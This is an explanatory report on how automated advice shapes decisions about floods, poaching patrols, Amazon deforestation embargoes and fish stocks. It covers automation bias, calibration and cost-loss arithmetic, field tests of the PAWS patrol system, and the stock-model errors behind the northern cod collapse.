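# Human-AI decisions in natural resources, infrastructure and development projects: where automated advice helps and where it misleads

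## How automated advice enters a decision

People who manage land, water, energy and public works often have a computer's forecast or recommendation when they make a decision. Park rangers plan patrols from maps of poaching risk. Fisheries ministers set catch limits from estimates of fish stocks, dam operators release water based on rainfall and river forecasts, and farmers use monsoon forecasts to pick a sowing date. Water utilities use predictions to choose where to dig, grid controllers respond to alarms, environmental officials use language models on long documents, and project sponsors set budgets from forecasts of cost and delay. In each case the software is a decision-support system, which gives a person a forecast, ranking, alert, draft or recommendation but leaves the decision to them.

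Since the early 1990s, researchers have studied people who make decisions with automated advice, first pilots and later mostly doctors. They ask whether the person and the software together do better than either alone, and why the pair sometimes does worse.

### Four sources of advice

A simulation model uses equations for cause and effect to calculate how a physical or biological system behaves, such as how rain runs off a hillside into a river or how a fish population grows. Modellers adjust the quantities they cannot measure well, for instance how fast the soil absorbs water, until the results match past records. They can then run the model for conditions nobody has seen, such as those a larger dam would create. If the equations leave out a process that matters, the answer will be wrong even if the data are good.

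A statistical model estimates a relationship from past records, usually in a form the analyst chose beforehand. An analyst might use the records of 200 earlier bridges to estimate how far bridges overrun their budgets. The estimate will be unreliable if there are too few records or if they cover the wrong kind of bridge.

Machine learning also works from past records and overlaps with statistics. The main difference is that the algorithm searches a much larger range of patterns across many variables, and the analyst may be unable to tell which pattern produced a given prediction. Some of those patterns reflect how people collected the data rather than what the analyst wants to predict.

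A language-model agent is software that uses a text-generating model and can search documents, run programs and carry out a task in several steps. It gives advice in prose, which can omit a relevant fact or invent one and still read as fluently as accurate advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that this fluency makes people trust the advice too much, but it found no study that tested this directly.

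Working systems often combine several kinds of tools. For example, a forecasting office may run a simulation, correct the output with machine learning and have a language model write the bulletin.

### From the rain gauge to the river bank

Suppose a contractor building a bridge keeps a crane and pumps on the river bank. Moving them to higher ground costs $20,000. A flood would do $100,000 of damage if they stayed. The site manager subscribes to a river forecast.

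A flood forecast begins with data from rain gauges and river gauges, but a gauge can jam, and a storm can fall between two gauges. A simulation model then converts rainfall into river levels for the next three days. The model can be wrong if, for example, a new housing estate upstream sheds water faster than the modellers assumed. The forecasting office may have computed a 30% chance of flooding, but the manager's screen shows an amber triangle, without the percentage or the time of the calculation. If she has time to think and a crew to call, she weighs the triangle against what she can see of the river and decides whether to act.

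That outcome is weak evidence of whether the decision was good, because a dry week should follow a 30% forecast seven times in ten. If the manager moves the crane and the flood arrives, the benefit is an avoided loss, which few people record.

Software can handle one or more stages of a decision. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) uses a common division into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A river forecast covers the first two. The message "move the crane today" also covers the third, leaving the manager to agree or refuse.

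Some faults appear only after a system has been running for a while. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was built on and those in which people use it. The housing estate is a small example, and a changed climate would be a larger one. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, describes a fatal crash in 2016. A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, a combination that was rare in its training data. The system gave no sign that the conditions were unfamiliar, and many forecasting models would give none either.

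A feedback loop arises when advice determines where people collect data, and developers then use those data to train the model that gives the next round of advice. For example, two districts may have equally leaky water mains, but a model ranks the north slightly higher, so the utility sends its inspectors there. The new records show many leaks in the north and almost none in the south, so the next model ranks the north higher still. The utility's hit rate, meaning the share of actions taken on advice that find what was predicted, may look excellent throughout, but it doesn't measure leaks under streets that nobody inspected.

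### When a probability justifies acting

The 30% in the river forecast would typically come from an ensemble forecast, which is a set of forecasts made with slightly different starting conditions or different models. Forecasters vary the starting conditions because they cannot measure the atmosphere exactly, and the spread of the results shows the uncertainty. If the river overflows its banks in 15 of 50 runs, the raw estimate is 30%.

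A flood probability can be taken at face value only if the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a forecasting office announces a 30% chance of flooding on many occasions, the river should flood on about 30% of them. Uncorrected ensemble forecasts are often poorly calibrated because every run shares the same flawed equations, which makes the spread of results too narrow. A single event is not enough to check calibration. Calibrated forecasts can also be unhelpful. An office that announced the long-run average every day would be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts would not help anyone tell a dangerous week from a safe one.

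Given a calibrated probability, the site manager can use the cost-loss rule. Call the cost of acting C, the loss that acting would prevent L, and the probability of the harm p. Acting costs C whatever the river does. Waiting costs L with probability p, so pL on average. Acting is cheaper when C is less than pL, that is, when

p > C/L.

Here C is $20,000 and L is $100,000, so the threshold is 0.2. At a 30% chance of flooding, waiting costs $30,000 on average and moving the crane costs $20,000, so she should move it. At 10%, waiting costs $10,000 on average, so she should leave it.

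Over 100 weeks with a 30% flood forecast, moving the crane every time costs $2 million and leaving it in place costs $3 million. Moving it therefore saves $1 million, even though 70 of the moves will precede no flood and look like false alarms. But if the office overstates the risk and floods follow only 10 of the 100 forecasts, leaving the crane would cost $1 million, and moving it every time would waste $1 million.

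The right threshold depends on the user's costs and losses. A neighbour who would pay $60,000 to protect $100,000 of equipment should wait for a probability above 60%. An office that sends an alert at 50% without giving the probability sets one threshold for both users, which is too high for the first and too low for the neighbour. The rule compares long-run averages, so a firm that a single flood would bankrupt has reason to act below 20%. L includes only the loss that acting would prevent, so if the crew can rescue just half the value of the equipment, the threshold doubles to 40%.

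### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than its reliability warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the manager pays to move the crane because of a forecast based on a jammed gauge, while the river in front of her is falling. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the water rises towards the pumps and nobody acts because no alert has arrived.

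Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that following wrong automated advice counts as bias only if evidence against the advice was within the person's reach. They distinguish a weak form, in which the person never looks at that evidence, from a strong form, in which the person looks at it and follows the system anyway. The condition matters a good deal outdoors, where a manager can look at a river but a farmer has no independent way to check next month's rain. If the farmer plants based on a wrong forecast, the fault may lie wholly with the forecast, and telling him to be more critical would not help.

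Under-reliance is the mistake of ignoring or dropping automated advice that is better than the alternative. Psychologists also call it algorithm aversion, and it often starts after people see the system make an error. A manager who has twice moved her crane unnecessarily because of a forecast may stop reading the forecasts, even though two dry weeks are weak evidence that they are unreliable. Any decision to depart from the system's advice is called an override, whether it is right or wrong.

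### Why a human check can lower accuracy

A person who reviews a system's advice can make the final decisions less accurate. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right, and a reviewer catches half of its 100 errors but also overrides a tenth of its correct answers. The reviewer fixes 50 answers and spoils 90, which leaves 860 correct, or 86%, compared with 90% for the system alone.

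If the advice is right with probability a, and the reviewer catches a share c of its errors and wrongly overrides a share f of its correct answers, the combined accuracy is a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c. Review improves accuracy only when (1 − a)c is greater than af, so a more accurate system needs a more selective reviewer. At 90% accuracy, the catch rate must be more than nine times the rate of wrong overrides, so a reviewer who catches half the errors must wrongly override fewer than one correct answer in 18. When the advice is right only 60% of the time, the reviewer from the first example raises accuracy to 74%.

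Accuracy measures weight all errors equally, but some errors do more harm than others. The reviewer in the example removed 50 errors and added 90, so her check still reduced total harm if the average error she removed was more than 1.8 times as harmful as the average error she added. Similarly, a dam operator may reduce total harm by accepting several needless water releases to avoid one overtopped dam.

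Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe one study that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI's advice 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to distrust the AI.

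### What the experiments have found

Early evidence comes from a 1992 flight simulator study, recounted by Jovchevski and colleagues, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots using it shut the engine down, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. In the classic account, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought together two mostly separate lines of research, one on operators who stop monitoring a machine (complacency) and one on people who follow bad advice (automation bias), and linked both to attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and automation bias tends to grow when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting analysis. Later reviewers also found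 automation bias in people with only one task, so it does not require a heavy workload.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a medical experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and even among very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. An error rate of 30% after a perfect start is a harsher test than most working tools would pose.

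Studies with larger samples have found smaller effects. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, cited in *From model failure to system harm*, systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Stein (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* that accurate AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 points in the same study, and that explanations of the biased output made no significant difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting them took extra work.

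Other experiments suggest that people do not defer to machines by default. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often. The design could detect only commission errors.

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025, with a total of 19,774 participants. Professional experience was the most consistent protection against automation bias, though experts remained vulnerable. Explanations often raised trust without improving decisions. Three of the papers, including a test with 124 police officers, found no automation bias. People in those studies accepted advice that matched what they already thought and resisted the rest. This selective acceptance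 needs a different remedy from automation bias, because reviewers who want to agree with the advice will accept it even if they feel no pressure to defer to the machine.

There is some evidence that it helps to have people commit to a judgment before they see the advice. In an experiment with 199 participants that Romeo and Conti describe, this and similar techniques reduced agreement with wrong advice more than explanations did, though participants liked them less. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports an effect in the same direction from a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. The person needs something to base a judgment on, so the method suits an engineer reading a safety case better than a farmer waiting for the monsoon.

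The standard reference on human-AI combinations in general has been the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54), but better than either alone when people were stronger (g = 0.46).

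Those experiments predate most work with current language models. The same three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, using software agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, and its findings were similar to the earlier ones. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Splitting a task between person and AI was associated with better results. So were explanations, which had made no difference in the 2024 analysis. Both findings are exploratory. The paper is a preprint, and the researchers checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each stage.

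Very little of this evidence comes from environmental or infrastructure work. None of the 35 studies in Romeo and Conti's table carries either label; 11 are in healthcare, and most of the rest concern defence, finance, public administration and hiring. The 2024 meta-analysis includes a satellite-image task. *AutoAnalysis* excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which rules out many of the tools that utilities and river managers use. The most closely related field is nuclear safety review, where Stein concedes that direct evidence is limited. He adds that most experiments concern decisions made in seconds or minutes, whereas a licensing review can last years. More time allows more checking, but it also lets reviewers grow used to a tool that is nearly always right and lose the skill they would need when it is wrong. The laboratory findings are therefore good evidence that these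 errors exist, but a poor guide to how often dam operators or permit officers make them.

### Three senses of accountability

When the crane ends up in the river, people will ask who was accountable, and they may mean different things by it.

They may want an explanation. The site manager can be accountable in that she must state what forecast she had, what else she knew and why she left the crane where it was. A written record helps if it contains her own reasoning. Stein warns that a review file that merely reproduces AI-generated reasoning still looks like a review but no longer functions as one.

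They may mean legal liability, that is, who has to pay or face a penalty. Liability depends on contracts, statutes and courts, and it can fall on someone who made no decision, such as the contractor's insurer. The forecasting office may have disclaimed responsibility in its terms of service.

Human oversight can also mean the power to change the decision. People easily assume this power exists, but it is often missing. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. Even operators who formally have the power to overrule a system may hesitate for fear that it will turn out to have been right, or may lack the time or expertise to challenge it.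 Laws that require human oversight of automated systems do not by themselves give operators this power, or the confidence, time and expertise to use it.

It is unclear whether holding people responsible makes them more careful. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds. Merely complying with procedure did not have this effect, and teams were no better than individuals at noticing what the automation had missed. Romeo and Conti judge that the idea lacks empirical support, and cite a hiring experiment with 93 participants in which stressing responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly they checked. Both could be right, since telling people they are responsible may not make them feel responsible. Even a site manager who checked the forecast perfectly could lose the crane, and have to explain the loss, if she needed head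 office's approval to move it.

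## Directing patrols and inspections: poaching risk maps and deforestation alerts

The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) is one of the few environmental decision-support systems that have been tested in the field. This machine-learning system predicts where rangers will find signs of poaching and plans patrol routes. Rangers remove the wire snares that poachers hide in grass and undergrowth, but they cannot search everywhere. At Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, for example, 72 rangers patrol about 4,300 square kilometres.

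Environmental agencies also have too few people to look for illegal forest clearing, and some use satellite images to decide where to act. Satellites can record clearings that no inspector has visited, whereas rangers can record only the snares they find. This difference affects how well the advice works and how well anyone can evaluate it.

### From patrol records to patrol routes

PAWS uses records from SMART, software in which rangers at more than 800 protected areas log what they see on patrol, including animals, campsites, cartridges and snares. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes how PAWS processes these records. The system divides a park into cells of one square kilometre and time into three-month periods. It estimates how far rangers travelled in each cell by joining up their GPS points, which are usually half an hour apart. It then adds facts about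 the cell, such as its slope, animal density and distance from roads, rivers, villages and patrol posts. It also includes the amount of patrolling in the previous period, because recent patrols may deter poachers. Each cell gets a 1 if rangers recorded poaching there during the period and a 0 otherwise.

The next step is the classifier, which estimates each cell's risk. Its main difficulty is that rangers can miss well-hidden snares, so records of no poaching are less reliable than records of poaching. Xu and colleagues therefore trained 10 to 20 models for each park. Every model used all the positive records but left out negative records from cells where rangers had covered less than a minimum distance, which varied from model to model. A weighted combination of the models gave the final estimate. On past records from three parks, its average AUC was between 0.70 and 0.78. AUC is the chance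 that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen cell with recorded poaching above a randomly chosen cell without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

The models are Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The uncertainty is large where there are few comparable records. At Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, it was highest in the south-east, where there are few patrol posts and rangers seldom go.

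Finally, the planner looks for routes that begin and end at a patrol post and fit the time available. It gives each cell the score

g(1 − βν),

where g is the predicted chance that rangers will detect poaching there, ν is the uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly the planner avoids uncertain cells. Suppose β is 1. A little-known cell with a 30% chance of a find and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 0.15. A well-known cell with a 20% chance and an uncertainty of 0.1 scores 0.18, so the planner favours it, even though the first cell is more likely to produce a find.

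Xu and colleagues report that planning in this way increases the detection of snares by an average of 30%, but this figure was calculated, not measured on patrols. They compared plans made with and without the uncertainty penalty, and scored both using the formula that contains the penalty. A plan designed to maximise a score should do at least as well on that score as any other plan, so the comparison was almost certain to favour the plans made with the penalty.

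The system also needs data that many parks lack. *Enhancing Poaching Predictions for Under-Resourced Wildlife Conservation Parks Using Remote Sensing Imagery*, a 2020 paper on PAWS, describes early tests of the system inside SMART at more than 20 parks. Some managers received nonsensical predictions because the only geographical information in their files was the park boundary. They could see that something was wrong, but a plausible map based on equally limited data would be harder to override.

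### Why most flagged cells can be empty

Records of poaching are often rare. They made up 14.3% of the records for Murchison Falls, 4.7% for Queen Elizabeth National Park, also in Uganda, and 0.36% for Srepok. A model that classified every cell in Srepok as safe would match more than 99% of the records but would not help rangers decide where to patrol.

Suppose a park has 10,000 cells and 50 of them, or 0.5%, contain a snare. A classifier flags 80% of the cells with snares (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It therefore flags 40 cells with snares and about 498 of the 9,950 without. Only 40 of the 538 flagged cells, or about 7%, contain a snare.

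If p is the share of cells with snares, s the sensitivity and f the share of empty cells wrongly flagged, the share of flagged cells that contain a snare is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

With the same s and f, the hit rate would be 73% in a park where 14.3% of cells contain snares. A manager therefore cannot assume that a hit rate from one park will hold in another. The developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.4% to reach a hit rate of even 50% in the first park.

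A 7% chance can still justify a patrol, since it is about 15 times the chance in a cell picked at random, but it would be discouraging to work with. Even if the classifier worked exactly as described, a team that visited ten flagged cells would have a 46% chance of choosing ten with no snares. Abandoning the map at that point would be under-reliance. Patrol teams would also miss some snares that were there, which would make the map look worse than it is.

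### What rangers found in Uganda and Cambodia

*AI for Social Impact* (2020), an overview by the system's developers, describes a first test in Queen Elizabeth National Park. Rangers spent a month visiting two rarely patrolled areas that the model had identified as hotspots. They found three sets of snares, which was better than the results of 91% of past months. Xu and colleagues consider the test inconclusive because it had no control group.

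Gholami, Ford and colleagues, in *Taking it for a Test Drive*, ran a larger five-month test there, using predictions for November 2016 to March 2017. They chose 27 areas of nine square kilometres each and classed an area as high-risk if the model predicted poaching in at least half of its nine cells. This gave five high-risk and 22 low-risk areas. They did not tell the rangers which areas were high-risk. Over 452 kilometres of walking, the rangers recorded 15 snare sightings in the high-risk areas and four in the low-risk ones. The high-risk areas had about nine times as many sightings per kilometre walked. The paper gives a ratio of twelve because it uses rounded rates.

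All 15 sightings in the high-risk group came from two of its five areas, and the four in the low-risk group came from three of its 22. Five areas picked at random from the 27 would have included at least two of the five with snares 22% of the time. The result is in the direction the model predicted, but it depends heavily on two areas.

Xu and colleagues then tested three levels of risk in two other parks, again without telling rangers the level. At Murchison Falls they chose blocks of four square kilometres that rangers had rarely patrolled, and the test ran for five months. At Srepok they chose 15 blocks of nine square kilometres, five at each level, and gave rangers the coordinates of each block's centre. The table counts cells in which rangers found signs of poaching, not individual snares. It combines two rounds at Murchison Falls, so a cell that rangers searched in both rounds counts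 twice.

| Park and dates | Predicted risk | Cells searched | Cells with poaching signs | Share | Distance (km) | Such cells per 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov 2017–Mar 2018 | High | 54 | 23 | 43% | 269.0 | 0.86 |
| | Medium | 55 | 12 | 22% | 115.3 | 1.04 |
| | Low | 23 | 3 | 13% | 57.7 | 0.52 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | High | 42 | 14 | 33% | 103.8 | 1.35 |
| | Medium | 40 | 5 | 13% | 111.4 | 0.45 |
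| | Low | 36 | 0 | 0% | 84.1 | 0 |

At Murchison Falls, the share of cells with finds follows the predicted order. But rangers walked about 5 kilometres in each high-risk cell, compared with 2.1 in each medium-risk cell and 2.5 in each low-risk one, and they find more snares when they walk farther. Per kilometre, the medium-risk cells had a slightly higher rate of finds than the high-risk ones. The per-kilometre rates in the last column are biased against the high-risk cells, however, because a cell counts only once however far rangers walk in it. The model therefore probably distinguished between risk levels better than those rates suggest, but less well than the shares suggest.

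Xu and colleagues suggest that rangers walked further in high-risk cells because their own judgement matched the model's predictions. If so, it is unclear how much the map added to what they already knew. None of these tests compared patrols planned using PAWS with patrols that experienced rangers planned without it.

Srepok offers better evidence that the risk levels predict poaching, because rangers covered similar distances at each level. A second round in February and March 2019 gave much the same result, with poaching signs in 7 of 22 high-risk cells, 2 of 25 medium-risk cells and no low-risk cells. However, the researchers had chosen widely separated risk levels, which are easier to distinguish than neighbouring cells on a real map.

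In the first round of test patrols at Srepok, rangers found poaching in 19 of 118 cells (16%), although only 0.36% of the park's past records were positive. The test patrols may have searched more carefully, or earlier patrols may have missed most of the snares. Either way, the past records helped to rank the cells but were a poor guide to how common poaching was.

Rangers at Srepok also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with their usual 200 or 300. Although this is the most striking result from the tests, it is one of the weakest pieces of evidence for PAWS. It relies on a comparison with earlier months, a method that Xu and colleagues had criticised in the first Queen Elizabeth test, and Srepok had more than doubled its ranger force since 2016. Rangers also detected poaching in 32 cells that month, more than the 19 they found in the test blocks over two months,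 so some of the snares apparently came from parts of the park outside those blocks.

The tests support the claim that the model can predict where rangers will find snares. They did not cover the route planner, measure animal numbers, or check whether poachers replaced the snares or moved to places that rangers were not visiting. Xu and colleagues count each snare removed as one animal potentially saved, which would overstate the benefit if poachers set another in its place. Researchers could answer these questions by assigning PAWS patrols to some zones at random, then surveying wildlife in and around those zones.

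More recent work has continued to improve the forecasts. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025) replaces decision trees and Gaussian processes with a type of generative model better known for producing images. Better forecasts would help rangers, but they would not show what happens to the animals.

### How patrols shape the next map

PAWS can get into the same kind of feedback loop as the inspections of leaky water mains. With β set high, the planner steers rangers away from the little-known cell in the earlier example. The rangers then collect no records there, so the cell's uncertainty stays high and the planner avoids it again. Poachers who noticed the pattern could work there undisturbed, while the hit rate on recommended routes remained good.

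Successful patrols can also distort the data. If rangers scare poachers away from a cell, the next records will show no poaching there, and a model trained on them may lower its risk estimate for that cell. PAWS uses past patrol effort as an input partly to allow for this, but the records cannot show what poachers would have done if the rangers had stayed away.

Xu and colleagues suggest sending some patrols where the uncertainty map shows the model is least certain. Many of those patrols would find nothing, which is a drawback when rangers judge their work by the snares they remove. A park could limit this drawback by reserving perhaps one patrol in ten for cells drawn at random. Those patrols would also show how much poaching the map fails to predict. Utilities searching for buried lead pipes face the same choice between digging where they expect lead and checking elsewhere.

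### Deforestation alerts in Brazil and Peru

Satellites weaken this feedback loop because they photograph forest whether or not inspectors have been there. They also let researchers measure the outcome, forest loss, regardless of where people patrolled.

Brazil's DETER system uses satellite images to alert the authorities to new clearings in the Amazon in near-real time. Its effect is hard to measure because inspectors go where clearing is worst, so a simple comparison of places with more and fewer inspections might suggest that inspections increase deforestation.

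Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023), in *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, used cloud cover to get around this problem. DETER cannot detect clearings under cloud, so cloudy areas produce fewer alerts and inspectors are less likely to go there. If clouds affect deforestation only by hiding it from the satellite, any extra clearing in cloudier areas must come from weaker enforcement. Cloud cover serves here as an instrumental variable, because it changes enforcement without anyone choosing to change it. They found that monitoring and enforcement reduced deforestation, and the result held under several checks.

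The main objection is that clouds also bring rain, which can affect farming and make forest harder to burn, so a convincing estimate has to separate the effect of rain from the effect of missing alerts. If rain discourages clearing, enforcement would look less effective than it is, but other links between weather and farming could bias the result either way. Clearing may also move from heavily inspected districts to lightly inspected ones, which would make a comparison between districts overstate the benefit. The estimate also measures the combined effect of alerts and the inspectors who acted on them, so it cannot be used to predict what alerts would achieve where nobody responds.

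The study in Peru avoided the cloud problem by assigning a programme to communities at random. *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* (Slough and colleagues, 2021) covered 76 indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon, 39 of which received the programme. Local monitors got monthly alerts from Peru's national forest-monitoring platform and were trained and paid to inspect the sites. The communities then decided how to respond. According to a news release from the Rainforest Foundation, a partner in the programme, deforestation was 52% lower than in the comparison communities in the first year and 21% lower in the second. The reductions were largest where illegal mining, logging and coca growing posed the most immediate threat.

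Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than the cloud comparison. However, the communities received alerts, training and pay together, so the trial cannot show whether alerts alone would have worked or whether paid patrols would have done as well without them. A group given pay and training but no alerts would have helped to separate these effects. The effect was smaller in the second year, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts. As in Brazil, loggers may have moved elsewhere, and if they moved into comparison communities, the programme would look more effective than it was.

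### Embargoes without a site visit

In Peru, someone walked to the site before the community acted, but Brazil's federal environmental agency, Ibama, can now act on satellite evidence alone. It does so by imposing a remote embargo, an order that prohibits the use of illegally cleared land. Previously, its agents had to visit each farm. Folhapress' *Câmara aprova urgência de projeto para barrar operações do Ibama* (2026) describes a 2025 operation that covered 70,000 hectares and 5,000 farms in five Amazon states, the largest of its kind up to then.

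Ibama explained its method in a technical note attached to *Ofício nº 32/2026/MMA* (2026), a letter to the Senate from the environment ministry (Ministério do Meio Ambiente e Mudança do Clima). For these embargoes, the agency relies on PRODES, an annual deforestation map that specialists make by examining satellite images. Ibama compares the cleared areas with a database of clearing permits, the registry in which landowners declare their property, and state records. It then groups many areas into a single embargo and publishes a notice in the official gazette. It selects targets mainly from a list of municipalities with high or rising deforestation.

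A study of Mato Grosso state in 2014, cited in the note, put the overall accuracy of PRODES at 94.5%, with errors of 7% for clearings it missed and 1.5% for areas it wrongly included. Ibama's table lists 3,830 embargoed properties. If 1.5% of mapped clearings were mistakes, spread evenly across properties, about 57 of those owners would face an embargo because of a misread image. This estimate assumes that one state in one year is typical. The study also tested only whether the trees were gone, and not the permit records that determine whether the clearing was illegal.

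Suppose a farmer in Pará cleared ten hectares with a valid permit that never reached the database. Ibama can embargo the land without writing to her first, so she may only learn of the embargo when a bank refuses her a loan. She can download the boundary from Ibama's public map, ask to see the case file, and then submit a defence with the permit, survey reports, photographs and her registry entry. She can argue that the clearing was legal, that she was not responsible, or that the embargo covers too much land, and she can appeal if she loses.

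If she proves that someone else cut the trees, she might avoid a fine but still have her land under embargo. Ibama treats the duty to restore forest as attached to the property, even when the owner inherited the damage. But the embargo should cover only the illegally cleared part, and a presentation by Ibama (2025) quotes a rule that exempts subsistence activities.

An owner who did clear forest illegally can ask Ibama to lift the embargo once the property complies with the law. One condition, according to a guide from OAB-PA, the bar association in Pará, is proof that the owner has carried out or paid for the required forest replacement. If it is unclear whether the land has recovered, an inspector visits, and for some owners this may be the first time an official sees the site.

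Challenging the embargoes in court has become harder. In October 2025 the Supreme Court suspended more than 20 lawsuits against them, pending a further ruling, and in November it clarified that decisions already issued in those cases were also suspended. It allowed Ibama to continue with the embargoes as long as affected people had a chance to defend themselves, which could come after the embargo.

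Ibama argues that warning offenders before an embargo would give them time to remove the timber and plant pasture, and that it often does not know who occupies the land. According to a statement in a Senado Federal record, however, producers cannot defend themselves beforehand and many embargoes lack a field check. A guide by the Brazilian mapping network MapBiomas (2023) has an intermediate option for registered properties, whose owners are at least listed, which is to notify the owner before the embargo. For unregistered land, it uses a public notice. Whether a hearing after the embargo is adequate depends largely on how many mistakes Ibama makes and how quickly it corrects them, and its note to the Senate gives neither figure.

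Brazil's lower house voted on 20 May 2026 to ban embargoes based solely on remote detection, according to O Liberal's *Câmara aprova projeto de lei que proíbe embargo ambiental*. The bill, which then went to the Senate, would also require advance notice. Opponents quoted in Correio Braziliense's *PL restringe as fiscalizações ambientais; entenda* (2026) say that remote sensing detects more than 90% of deforestation, so a ban would weaken most enforcement. In September the Senate passed a separate bill on how owners can bring embargoed land back into compliance, as Senado Notícias' *Vai à Câmara projeto que facilita desembargo de área com infração ambiental* (2026) reports.

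A third proposal would require human supervision of decisions with legal effects when agencies use AI, sensors and drones for environmental protection. A Senate committee approved it on 4 November 2026, according to Senado Notícias' *Avança projeto que prevê uso de IA e drones na proteção ambiental* (2026). The farmer in Pará needs someone to check her permit. Ibama could reasonably say that specialists already examine the PRODES images, but they are checking whether the forest has gone.

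## Setting catch limits from stock models: the northern cod

Northern cod is the stock of Atlantic cod that lives off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. It supported one of the world's largest fisheries until 1992, when the Canadian government closed it because so few fish were left. Through most of the 1980s, government scientists had greatly overestimated the stock, and ministers had set catch limits to match. Ministers depended on these estimates, which no one could check directly because the cod in the sea can't be counted.

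### From catch records to a catch limit

A stock assessment is a model that estimates how many fish there are and how many die each year. The assessments of the 1980s worked backwards through the catches of each year-class (all the cod born in one year). Suppose boats caught 200,000 fish from a year-class during a year and 300,000 were still alive at the end of it. The year-class must have started that year with 500,000 fish, plus however many died of hunger, disease or predators.

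Assessments express those other deaths as a natural mortality rate, M. Without fishing, a share e^(−M) of the fish would survive the year, so about 18% die if M is 0.2. If boats took their whole catch C at mid-year, the number alive at the start was

N(start) = N(end) × e^M + C × e^(M/2).

Raising M from 0.2 to 0.5, with the same catch and survivors, raises the estimated size of the year-class at the start of the year from 587,000 fish to 751,000. M is hard to measure in the wild, so modellers often assume a value, and the northern cod assessments of the 1980s used 0.2 for every year. The choice matters less for some stocks. When *Bayesian stock assessment of Pacific herring in Prince William Sound, Alaska* replaced an M of 0.25 with 0.15 or 0.35, the forecast biomass (total weight of fish) changed by about 2,000 tonnes in either direction, roughly a tenth.

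Working backwards is most reliable for year-classes that have died out. For fish still in the sea, scientists have to estimate the number of survivors using an index of abundance, which can come from a research ship that tows a standard net every year or from the catch rates of fishing boats. Ministers need the estimate for the current year, which depends most heavily on this index.

Scientists multiply the estimate by a target harvest rate to get a recommended catch. Canada's target for northern cod in the 1980s was roughly a fifth of the fishable stock each year. If the estimate is 1 million tonnes, the recommended catch is 200,000 tonnes. If the true stock is 500,000 tonnes, that catch removes 40% of it.

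### Why trawlers kept finding fish

Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968 and fell through the 1970s, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's latest assessment, *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). In 1977 Canada extended its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles, which kept out most foreign trawlers, and Canadian companies expanded their fleets. Government scientists used trawlers' catch rates and research surveys to judge how well the stock was recovering.

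The relation between catch rate and abundance is often written

CPUE = qN^β,

where CPUE is catch per unit of fishing effort (tonnes per hour of trawling, for example), N is abundance and q is a constant. The exponent β describes how closely catch rates follow the stock. If β is 1, they fall in proportion. If β is 0.5 and the stock falls by 75%, the catch rate drops to √0.25, or half its former level. A scientist who assumed that β was 1 would conclude that half the fish remained when only a quarter did. After a 90% fall, the same assumption would overstate the stock by a factor of more than three, so the error is largest when the stock is in most danger.

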